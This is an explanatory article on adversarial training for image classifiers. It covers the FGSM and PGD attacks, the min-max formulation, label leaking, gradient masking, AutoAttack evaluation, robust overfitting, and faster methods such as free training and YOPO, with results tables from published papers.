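# Adversarial training for robust neural networks: fast variants and feature scattering

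## Adversarial examples and how training against them works

Adversarial training makes a neural network more resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes in its inputs. During training, an attack algorithm alters the training examples to make the network misclassify them, and the network learns the correct answers for the altered versions. Croce and Hein (2020) tested more than fifty published models in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* and found that the most robust ones came from variants of this method. Its drawback is the extra computation needed to run the attack at every training step.

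Adversarial training guards against evasion attacks, in which someone changes an input at test time so that a trained model misclassifies it. The attacker does not alter the training data or the model. NIST, the United States standards agency, lists evasion among the most widely studied and effective attacks on machine learning. Most research on adversarial training concerns image classifiers, where the altered input, known as an adversarial example, can look identical to the original. Other kinds of input are also vulnerable. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017, first released in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files.

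### The attacker and the budget

A claim of robustness needs a statement of what the attacker can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this statement the threat model and divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In the work that follows, the attacker usually aims to cause any wrong answer. The attacker has full knowledge of the architecture, the weights and the defence, which researchers call the white-box setting. This assumption comes from cryptography, where Kerckhoffs' principle holds that a defender cannot count on keeping the method secret. It is also cautious, since a network that withstands a fully informed attacker withstands a less informed one too.

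The attacker's capability is limited by a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make. For images, the budget normally applies to each pixel value separately (a limit on the ℓ∞ norm). A colour image stores three values per pixel, each a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. The most common budget, 8/255, therefore lets the attacker move every value up or down by at most eight levels, about 3% of the range. Carlini and colleagues concede that such a limit matches real attackers poorly, but they defend it because a network that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats.

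A network's clean accuracy is the percentage of unmodified test images that it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy is the percentage that it still classifies correctly after a specified attack modifies them.

Researchers measure both on a few standard image collections. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, and CIFAR-100 has the same format but 100 classes. SVHN consists of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. ImageNet contains over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version with 200 classes at 64 × 64 pixels. Older experiments often use MNIST, a set of small greyscale handwritten digits that is much easier than the rest.

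### From a linear score to the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain how changes too small to notice can add up to a wrong answer. Suppose that a classifier multiplies each input value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. An attacker who adds a perturbation η changes the score by

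w·η = w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ.

Each term wᵢηᵢ depends on the change to only one input value, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. Since |ηᵢ| ≤ ε, term i can contribute at most ε|wᵢ|. The attacker reaches this maximum by raising the input value by ε where the weight is positive and lowering it by ε where the weight is negative. The best perturbation is therefore η = ε · sign(w), which shifts the score by ε · m · n, where m is the mean absolute weight and n is the number of inputs.

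A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values. With a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, an attacker who chooses the sign of each change so that they all push the score in the same direction can shift it by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. For weights of equal size, it is 0.0314 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The chosen signs have about 55 times the effect of the random ones, even though both perturbations change every input value by the same amount. The gap widens with resolution. At 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet, the same weights and budget give a shift of about 47 for chosen signs and 0.12 for random ones.

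A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image one can approximate its loss L (the number that training tries to make small) by a straight line. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, then takes the place of the weights w. This gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label. The attack needs a single forward-backward pass, meaning one evaluation of the network plus one gradient computation.

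Goodfellow and colleagues first tried FGSM on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, a case in which the straight-line approximation gives the true worst perturbation. With a budget of 0.25, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images at the same budget. Training on FGSM examples reduced that figure to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size helped little, as the arithmetic above suggests, and left the figure at 86.2%.

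It is less clear that near-linearity explains why adversarial examples exist. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones, which is evidence against the explanation. FGSM can still work if the explanation is wrong, as long as the slope at the original image gives a direction that raises the loss. But nonlinearity limits the attack, because the slope may change within the distance ε, and a single full-length step then misses points where the loss is higher.

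### Several small steps

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with the bending by taking shorter steps and recomputing the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack for both training and testing. One step reads

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed region. With a limit on each pixel value, projection is simple clipping: a value that has strayed more than ε from the original goes back to the edge of its interval, and a value below 0 or above 1 goes back to that range.

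For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point within the budget of 8/255 and took seven steps of 2/255. A pixel value that was originally 100 on the 0–255 scale can therefore move between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient is positive for the first two steps, the value goes to 107 and then to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step lowers the value to 106. FGSM can't make this correction because it takes only one step. Biggio and colleagues' earlier attack on PDF detectors worked in much the same way, taking gradient steps and returning the sample to the boundary whenever it had moved too far.

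### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of adversarial training as a single formula:

min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

The inner maximum finds the allowed perturbation δ that most increases the loss for each image x with label y. The outer minimum fits the weights θ to make this worst-case loss small on average over the data (the average is written E). A network that reached a loss near zero would resist every perturbation within the budget, whatever method an attacker used to find it. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so FGSM and PGD approximate it.

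One training step with the seven-step attack runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images with their labels, and add to each image a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Holding the weights fixed, compute the loss and its gradient with respect to the pixels. Move every pixel value by α along the sign of its gradient, then project.
3. Repeat until the attack has taken seven steps.
4. Feed the perturbed images to the network with their original labels, compute the gradient with respect to the weights, and update the weights once.

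Ordinary training needs only the last of these, so the seven-step attack raises the count from one forward-backward pass to eight.

The weight update treats the perturbation as a constant, although the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this shortcut when the loss function is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this and relied on observing that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training. The justification therefore weakens as the attack gets cruder, which is a concern for any method that reduces the computation used for the attack.

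Researchers also differ on how many clean images to keep in each training batch. Mądry and colleagues replaced every image with its attacked version, while Goodfellow and colleagues gave the clean and attacked versions equal weight. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked 16 of the 32 images in each ImageNet batch.

### Label leaking and gradient masking

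Training can reduce a network's loss on attacked images and still leave it easy to fool. For example, Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples and found that it classified FGSM-attacked images more accurately than clean ones. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, and its single step changes the image so predictably that the pattern of signs in the perturbation can reveal the label. The network learns to predict the label from this pattern instead of from the image, which Kurakin and colleagues called label leaking. They counted a label as leaked when the network classified an image correctly after an attack that used the true label but incorrectly after an attack that did not.

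In their experiments, label leaking disappeared when the attack took several steps or didn't use the true label. Withholding the true label may not be a complete remedy, because experiments in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) showed label leaking even when the attack had no access to the true labels. This suggests that taking only a single step is part of the cause.

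Gradient masking is a different failure, in which the model's gradients become useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. Large logits, the network's raw class scores before conversion to probabilities, are enough to cause it. Multiplying all logits by a large constant doesn't change the network's decisions, but it pushes the probability of the predicted class so close to 1 that the gradient of cross-entropy, the usual training loss, rounds to zero in computer arithmetic. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, which is then also zero, so it leaves the input unchanged. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero. When they divided the logits by a constant, the same attack measured the model's robustness much more accurately.

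Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven depended on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other in part. PGD adversarial training was one of the two that did not depend on masking. Athalye and colleagues also drew up a list of warning signs:

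- a one-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step attack;
- an attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none;
- a larger budget does not make attacks more successful, or an unlimited one fails to reach 100%.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats gradient masking as a matter of degree and proposes ways to measure it.

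### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

A successful attack on an image proves that the network is vulnerable there, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the image is safe, because the attack may be too weak. Robust accuracy counts every failed attack as a safe image, so it either matches the network's true robustness or overstates it. Checking every allowed variant of an image is infeasible. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, each with up to 17 permitted levels, so the number of variants can have about 3,780 digits.

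A network's measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used to test it. The best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Each attack gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. In rare cases, a mathematical proof also gives a lower bound. Croce and Hein cite an MNIST network with a verified robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and their own attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value lies between those two figures.

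Croce and Hein combined four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack, so that evaluators could not accidentally weaken the test through poor settings. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that start with a large step size and halve it when the loss stops rising. APGD-CE maximises cross-entropy. Targeted APGD-DLR tries to push the image into each of nine wrong classes in turn, using a loss that builds on the margin loss. The margin loss is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit, and is positive when the attack succeeds. The DLR loss divides a similar difference by the spread among the top logits, so multiplying all the logits by a constant does not change it.

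The third attack, targeted FAB, uses gradients to search for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, and it succeeds if that perturbation fits within the budget. Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes and uses only the network's output scores to choose which to keep, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

AutoAttack combines several attacks because each can fail on some models. On one CIFAR-10 model, APGD-CE left accuracy at 89.48%, while targeted APGD-DLR reduced it to zero. On another, FAB had no effect, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. Across 49 models without random components, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases. Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test for new defences. Its results are still only upper bounds on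 robust accuracy, as with any other attack.

### Rival ways to solve the inner problem

Researchers disagree about adversarial training mostly over how much computation to spend on the inner maximization. Mądry and colleagues take several gradient steps because they think a network trained against a weak attack may learn to resist only that attack. Other researchers keep repeated perturbations but use each gradient computation to update both the image and the weights. A third group takes one step, as FGSM does, and tries to fix its weaknesses with less computation than several steps would require.

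Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, changed the inner problem. Their attack perturbs a whole batch of images, without using the labels, so that their features, the network's internal description of them, move as far as possible from those of the clean batch. This is measured by the optimal transport distance, the smallest total distance over all ways of matching one set of points to another. Because the attack maximises one quantity while training minimises another, this is no longer a min-max problem in the sense of the formula above.

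These views differ on questions that experiments could, in principle, settle. Networks trained with single-step attacks sometimes lose their robustness suddenly, and researchers disagree about whether they can reliably prevent this. The robust accuracy first reported for feature scattering was unusually high, but later tests with AutoAttack found it to be far lower. Comparisons between methods have often mixed different architectures, training schedules and data, and *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) is a recent attempt to compare more than twenty fast methods under the same conditions. Researchers also disagree about how much accuracy on ordinary images a robust network must lose, and whether the computational savings found on small images carry over to large vision and language models.

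## The case for training against a multi-step attack

The argument for a multi-step attack starts from the guarantee in the min-max formula, which covers every attack within the budget. Training can only approach this guarantee if its attack comes close to the worst perturbation, because a network can have a low loss on examples from a weak attack and still have a high loss elsewhere in the allowed region. Mądry and colleagues therefore had to show that a practical attack gets near the inner maximum, and that training on its examples lowers the worst-case loss.

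### How close PGD gets to the worst perturbation

The loss of a neural network has many separate peaks, and gradient ascent reaches only a nearby one. Earlier researchers who considered a min-max formulation judged the inner maximization too hard and replaced the loss with its linear approximation, which leads to FGSM. Mądry and colleagues tested whether this difficulty mattered in practice. They took five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 random points within the perturbation budget around each image, and ran each one until the loss stopped rising.

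The runs' final perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region and nearly at right angles to each other, so the runs had not all reached the same maximum. Their losses nevertheless clustered tightly, without outliers. In a related experiment, the loss levelled off after a few steps. If these results hold generally, one random start and a few steps do nearly as well as thousands of restarts, so the attack needs little enough computation to use during training.

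Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks. They compared this to cryptography, where a system only has to withstand attackers with limited computing time. One of their tests agrees with the conjecture. When they ran PGD on the margin loss instead of cross-entropy, their CIFAR-10 network was 46.8% accurate, compared with 45.8% under ordinary PGD. But the restarts covered only a few images, and 100,000 runs of PGD can all miss the same narrow peak in the loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that such peaks could exist.

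### From the attack to the weight update

Danskin's theorem connects the attack to the weight update. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one image:

φ(θ) = max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y).

If the loss is smooth and a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, the theorem gives

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y),

where the gradient on the right treats δ* as a constant. A small change in the weights also moves the worst perturbation, but at a maximum the loss no longer rises in any allowed direction, so this movement has almost no effect on the loss.

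A toy loss with one weight θ and one input, perturbed by δ, shows why the quality of the attack matters. Let L = θδ − δ²/2, with δ between −1 and 1. For θ = 0.6, the worst perturbation is δ = 0.6. The gradient with respect to θ there is also 0.6, which is the slope of the worst-case loss. An attack that stops early at δ = 0.2 gives a gradient of 0.2, which has the right sign but is a third of the right size. If a poor attack ends at δ = −0.2, the gradient has the wrong sign and the update increases the worst-case loss.

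Real networks violate the theorem's conditions, and Mądry and colleagues responded to each violation. Common network components put kinks in the loss, but these take up no volume, so training should almost never land exactly on one. PGD finds a local maximum rather than the global one, but the theorem still applies to a smaller region in which that local maximum is the highest point. The update then lowers the loss at the adversarial example PGD found, though not necessarily at a worse one elsewhere.

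When several perturbations are equally bad, an update based on one of them can raise the worst-case loss, although Mądry and colleagues claimed that the update lowers it whichever maximum the attack finds. Suppose that one perturbation gives a loss of θ and another gives −θ, so that they tie at θ = 0. An update that lowers the first loss makes θ negative, which raises the second loss and therefore the worst-case loss. The restart experiment found many distant peaks of nearly equal height, so near-ties may be common. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect multi-step training to work, but the main evidence that it does comes from experiments.

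### Early failures of single-step training

Mądry and colleagues trained a small CIFAR-10 network and a version with layers ten times wider, each in three ways. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, and both attacks have a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | small | 92.7 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary | wide | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
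| FGSM | small | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 |
| FGSM | wide | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| PGD, 7 steps | small | 79.4 | 51.7 | 43.7 |
| PGD, 7 steps | wide | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

The networks trained on FGSM examples did better on FGSM images than on clean ones, a sign of label leaking. Under PGD they classified no images correctly, which was even worse than networks with ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues noted that FGSM can be adequate for smaller budgets, where the loss is close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar perturbations.

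Kurakin and colleagues had already seen the same failure on ImageNet. Their main experiments used a single-step attack that moves the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, so it does not need the true label. With a budget of 8/255, their adversarially trained network classified 74.5% of the attacked images correctly, against 27.2% for an ordinary network. When the same attack took ten small steps, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 3.0% and the ordinary network's was 1.8%. Label leaking does not explain this well, because the adversarially trained network was less accurate on images from the single-step attack than on clean ones.

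Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) offered an explanation in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. Single-step training minimises the loss at the one point the attack produces, and a network can reach a low loss there in two ways. It can become robust, so that every allowed perturbation is harmless, or it can change the shape of its loss so that the gradient at the original image leads to a harmless perturbation. Training does not favour the first over the second.

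Their measurements indicate that training had changed the shape of the loss in Kurakin and colleagues' network. On an ordinary network of the same design, the single-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack could find, compared with only 7% on the trained network. The trained network's loss had become sharply curved around the images, so the slope at an image poorly predicted the loss further away. The loss had not become flat, since the average gradient was larger than in the ordinary network (0.17 against 0.10).

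Tramèr and colleagues then built an attack to get around the curvature. It takes a random step of half the allowed perturbation size, then uses the other half for a single gradient step from the new point. This raised the trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%, although the attack still computed only one gradient. Two gradient steps produced an error rate of 58.3%, so for this network, a random first step worked better than one that followed the gradient at the original image.

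Adding the same random step to training did not make the network robust to a multi-step attack. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on examples from the new attack. It classified over 90% of such examples correctly, but only 18.0% of those made with twenty steps of PGD. Wong and others later got better results with a larger random step.

Tramèr and colleagues' remedy was to keep the single step but take some of the perturbations from other, already trained networks. The network being trained could not weaken these perturbations, because they did not depend on its weights. On ImageNet, this reduced the highest error rate under attacks transferred from other networks from 40.8% to 33.4%. It did not help against a white-box attacker, who has full access to the network and could still succeed about as often with several steps or with a random step followed by a gradient step. Training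 against a multi-step attack remained the more convincing defense in that setting, because such an attack recomputes the gradient after leaving the original image.

### The role of network capacity

A robust classifier's decision boundary must not only separate the images of different classes, as an ordinary classifier's does, but also stay outside the allowed region around each image. Such a boundary can be much more complicated, so Mądry and colleagues expected robust networks to need more capacity, meaning more or wider layers.

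They tested this on MNIST with a very small network whose size they doubled repeatedly. The smallest versions learned to classify clean digits under ordinary training, but under PGD training they gave the same answer for every image. Larger versions reached lower losses on attacked images. With a large enough network and a budget of 0.3, the final MNIST model classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10 under PGD training, the wider network gained about eight percentage points of clean accuracy over the small one but only about two points of robust accuracy, and it still misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

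Limited network capacity may also explain a result that counts against multi-step training. Kurakin and colleagues tried it on ImageNet and gained no robustness, while accuracy on clean images fell significantly. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. In their single-step experiments, robustness to single-step attacks rose steadily as they widened the network from half to twice its usual size. If robustness does require larger networks, multi-step training will need even more computation, because each forward-backward pass will take more.

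### Counting the cost

Training against a K-step attack takes K + 1 forward-backward passes per update, K for the attack and one for the weight update. Ordinary training takes 1 pass per update, single-step adversarial training takes 2, and ten-step adversarial training takes 11.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, or 391 batches of up to 128. Training for 200 epochs, each of which uses every image once, therefore takes 78,200 weight updates. Ordinary training needs one forward-backward pass on a batch per update. Single-step training needs two, or 156,400 in total, and ten-step training needs eleven, or 860,200. The steps of an attack must run one after another because each starts from the result of the last, so adding processors does not remove the delay.

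*Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports that the seven-step CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues took 4,966 minutes, or nearly 83 hours. Much of that time came from slow training in general rather than from the attack, since Wong and colleagues ran seven-step training in 69 minutes with a different network and techniques that also speed up ordinary training. These techniques shorten every method's running time, but seven-step training still needs eight passes per update.

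For single-step adversarial training on ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues used 50 machines, each processing 32 images at a time, and made about 150,000 weight updates. They attacked only half of the images, so each machine needed 48 single-image passes per update. A ten-step attack on the same 16 images would have raised this to 192, four times as many. Wong and colleagues cited 50 hours as the best earlier time they knew of for training a robust ImageNet classifier, at a perturbation budget of only 2/255. That time came from a method that reuses gradients to avoid the computation of a full multi-step attack.

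Li, Jana and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, called PGD training the most successful defence in practice, even though it is slow. They reported that it often takes ten times as long as ordinary training, and that a moderately large network takes several days to train.

### Robust overfitting

Long training runs can also make a network less robust on test images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues with a ten-step attack and tracked robust accuracy on the test images for 200 epochs. They divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy reached 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% by the end, although the network kept improving on the attacked training images.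 They called this robust overfitting.

The same pattern appeared on other image datasets. In the table below, the best checkpoint is the saved copy of the weights with the highest robust accuracy on the test images. All figures are percentages.

| Data and budget | Robust, best checkpoint | Robust, end | Clean, best checkpoint | Clean, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
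| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 63.0 | 49.5 |

On the three smaller datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell, so tracking only clean accuracy would have missed the decline. The ImageNet result is less certain, because Rice and colleagues continued training a published network and its robust accuracy varied widely over the last few epochs.

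Robust overfitting differs from the catastrophic overfitting of single-step training, in which the network suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks. A stronger attack on the training images can reveal catastrophic overfitting. In robust overfitting, the network still resists the attack on the training images but resists the same attack less and less on new images, so a stronger training attack does not protect against it. Robust overfitting can also occur in single-step training. When Rice and colleagues reduced the step size enough to avoid catastrophic overfitting, robust accuracy still fell from 46.3% to 40.2%.

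The cause remains unclear. Ordinary networks usually keep improving on test images during long training, or at least do not get much worse. Rice and colleagues tried wider networks, which had higher robust accuracy at both the best and final checkpoints, but the gap between the two remained. Reducing the learning rate more gradually made the accuracy curves smoother, but they peaked lower and still declined in the same way.

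### Early stopping, more data and weight averaging

The simplest response is to stop training at the peak, or to save checkpoints and keep the best one. Choosing the checkpoint by its score on the test images would make that score too optimistic, so Rice and colleagues chose it using 1,000 held-out training images. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, the checkpoint chosen this way had a robust accuracy of 53.1%, against 53.3% for the best checkpoint on the test images. Early stopping can also save computation, since the second half of a 200-epoch run is unnecessary if the peak comes soon after epoch 100.

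Early stopping accounted for most of the apparent improvement of TRADES over PGD training. TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training that balances clean and robust accuracy, had reported a robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, and many saw this as a large improvement. Rice and colleagues found that its published code stopped one epoch after the first learning-rate reduction. When they let it run to the end, robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Early-stopped PGD training reached 57.7% with the same architecture and type of test attack. This stronger PGD result also raised the standard for faster methods. Li and colleagues found that early-stopped PGD training had clearly higher robust accuracy than the single-step method of Wong and colleagues.

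Other common remedies for overfitting did no better than early stopping. Rice and colleagues tested penalties on large weights, cutout (which hides a random patch of each image) and mixup (which blends pairs of images and their labels). Cutout did best when training ran to the end, but its robust accuracy was 51.2%, compared with 53.1% for early stopping alone.

More data had a larger effect. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, and the best checkpoint reached 59.8% robust accuracy. But robust accuracy fluctuated by several points between the final epochs and averaged only 52.9%. They selected the 59.8% from these noisy test results, so it probably overstates the gain somewhat. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used 20 million CIFAR-10-style images from a generative model. Adding these images moved the best checkpoint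 from around epoch 87 of 400 to the end of training, and early stopping made little difference. Short runs then left the network undertrained, so this remedy needs the computation that early stopping would save.

Weight averaging works on the network's weights instead of its data. After each update, the training program adjusts a second copy of the weights, θ̄, according to

θ̄ ← τθ̄ + (1 − τ)θ,

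where τ is slightly below 1, and the averaged copy becomes the final network. This needs no additional attack steps and adds little to the cost of training. With τ = 0.999, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 updates, or about two and a half epochs of CIFAR-10 at 391 updates per epoch. An average of this length can smooth out fluctuations from one epoch to the next, like those in the experiment with 500,000 additional images. It has less power against a decline that lasts for tens of epochs, because the averaged weights soon follow the current ones. A longer average keeps more of the earlier, more robust weights, but it also keeps more of the weights from before the network had finished learning. Weight averaging therefore works better alongside early stopping than as a replacement for it.

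## The case for reusing gradients or taking a single step

Seven-step PGD training computes eight gradients for every weight update and uses seven of them only to perturb the images. In 2019 and 2020, three groups of researchers argued that most of this computation is unnecessary. Researchers still use their methods, but the scores below date from then. Most come from PGD tests rather than AutoAttack, and the multi-step results that the new methods were meant to match were lower than those later achieved with early stopping.

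### Free adversarial training

A forward-backward pass computes the loss from the input and then works back through the layers to find the gradients. The backward half can produce the gradient for the weights and, at almost no extra cost, the gradient for the pixels. PGD training uses only one of the two in any given pass. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, proposed using both every time. Their algorithm runs as follows:

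1. Before training begins, set the perturbation δ to zero.
2. Add δ to a batch of images and run one forward-backward pass, which gives a gradient for the weights and a gradient for the pixels.
3. Update the weights with the weight gradient. Move δ by a full ε along the sign of the pixel gradient, and clip it to between −ε and ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the same batch until it has had m passes.
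5. Go on to the next batch, but keep δ from the last one as the starting point.

Without the repeats, called replays, each image would receive only one attack step before training moved to the next batch. To keep the replays from multiplying the computation, Shafahi and colleagues divide the number of epochs by m, the number of passes per batch. With m = 8, a schedule of 200 epochs becomes 25 runs through the CIFAR-10 training set. Each run has 391 batches, so training takes 78,200 passes in total, the same number as 200 epochs of ordinary training. Seven-step PGD training for 200 epochs takes 625,600.

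Reusing gradients saves computation but makes the attack less precise. The weights change after every attack step, so each perturbation is based on a slightly older version of the network than the one that trains on it. The first replay of each batch also starts with the perturbation left over from the previous batch, which was computed for different images and acts much like noise.

Replaying a batch may make the network forget other images while it trains repeatedly on the same ones. Shafahi and colleagues tested for this by adding replays to ordinary training, without any attack. Clean accuracy fell as m grew, but even at m = 16 it stayed above that of a PGD-trained network.

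"Adversarial Training for Free!" compares free training on CIFAR-10 with the network that Mądry and colleagues had released, which was trained against a seven-step attack. Accuracy is in per cent, and the perturbation budget is 8/255.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 | 0.0 | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5 | 33.9 | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.8 | 41.2 | 800 |
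| Free, m = 8 | 86.0 | 46.8 | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.9 | 46.3 | 785 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3 | 45.8 | 5,418 |

With eight replays, free training matched PGD training in about a seventh of the time. On CIFAR-100, it reached 25.9% robust accuracy, against 22.8% for PGD training. Robust overfitting probably lowered the PGD result. Rice and colleagues described this problem a year later, and it reduced their own CIFAR-100 network's robust accuracy by almost seven points.

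The method mattered most for ImageNet, where earlier groups had used 53 or 128 graphics processors (GPUs) to train against multi-step attacks. Shafahi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image classifier, in under 50 hours on a single workstation with four P100 GPUs. They used m = 4 and a budget of 2/255. The model classified 64.4% of clean images correctly and 43.4% under 50 steps of PGD. The corresponding figures for an ordinary ResNet-50 were 76.0% and 0.05%.

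At a budget of 4/255, they also trained a ResNet-50 against two-step PGD. It reached 36.3% robust accuracy and 64.1% clean accuracy, compared with 31.8% and 60.2% for free training, but took 10,435 minutes to train instead of 3,016. Free training of the 152-layer version nearly matched its robust accuracy, at 36.0%. This took about 2.4 times as long as free training of the 50-layer version, but still less time than two-step training of the smaller network. A larger network would presumably have helped two-step training too, so this is an argument about what each method can achieve with a fixed amount of computation. Researchers still choose free training for this reason, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) used it to produce the robust networks for its experiments.

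### Restricting most attack steps to the first layer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, found a different redundancy. A perturbation enters the network through the first layer, and the later layers respond to it only through that layer's output. Write f₀ for the first layer. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation is then

∇_δ L = p · ∂f₀(x + δ)/∂δ,

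where p is the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. Computing p takes a full pass through the network, but the other factor involves only one layer. The method, known as YOPO, therefore computes p once and uses it for several attack steps. The version called YOPO-m-n works like this:

1. Run a full forward-backward pass on the perturbed batch and record p.
2. Holding p fixed, update the perturbation n times, each time recomputing only the first layer's part of the gradient.
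3. Do this m times in all, adding up the weight gradients for the perturbed images along the way.
4. Update the weights once, using the sum.

YOPO-5-3 takes fifteen attack steps but needs only five full passes, because the same passes supply the weight gradients, whereas ten-step PGD needs eleven full passes. As Zhang and colleagues pointed out, free training with m replays is almost the same as YOPO-m-1, except that YOPO updates the weights only after it finishes with a batch.

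Holding p fixed is an approximation, because p depends on the perturbation. Suppose the first layer outputs h = 2δ and the remaining layers give a loss of h − h²/2. Then p = 1 − h, and the loss peaks at δ = 0.5. At δ = 0, p equals 1, so three steps of 0.2 with p held fixed take δ to 0.6. A fresh pass then gives p = −0.2, and three more steps take δ back to 0. PGD with the same step size would recompute p at each step and end up alternating between 0.4 and 0.6. The approximation does no harm where the later layers are close to linear, because p then hardly changes.

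The first layer in this example is linear, so its derivative is constant and the three steps that reuse the gradient are equivalent to one step of 0.6. The same is true of a plain convolution, the usual first layer of an image classifier. In such a network, reusing the gradient makes the attack's step larger but does not help it follow a curved loss.

Zhang and colleagues justified the method with Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result from optimal control theory. It gives conditions that the best perturbation must meet, and in those conditions the perturbation appears with only the first layer's weights. But the theorem uses the p at the optimum and does not guarantee that keeping a p from elsewhere for several steps leads there, so the case for YOPO has to rest on experiments. The main CIFAR-10 results, from a wide 34-layer network, were as follows.

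| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 5 steps | 89.7 | 43.9 | 1,574 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 87.3 | 47.0 | 2,713 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.3 | 47.0 | 667 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 87.3 | 43.0 | 299 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.7 | 48.0 | 476 |

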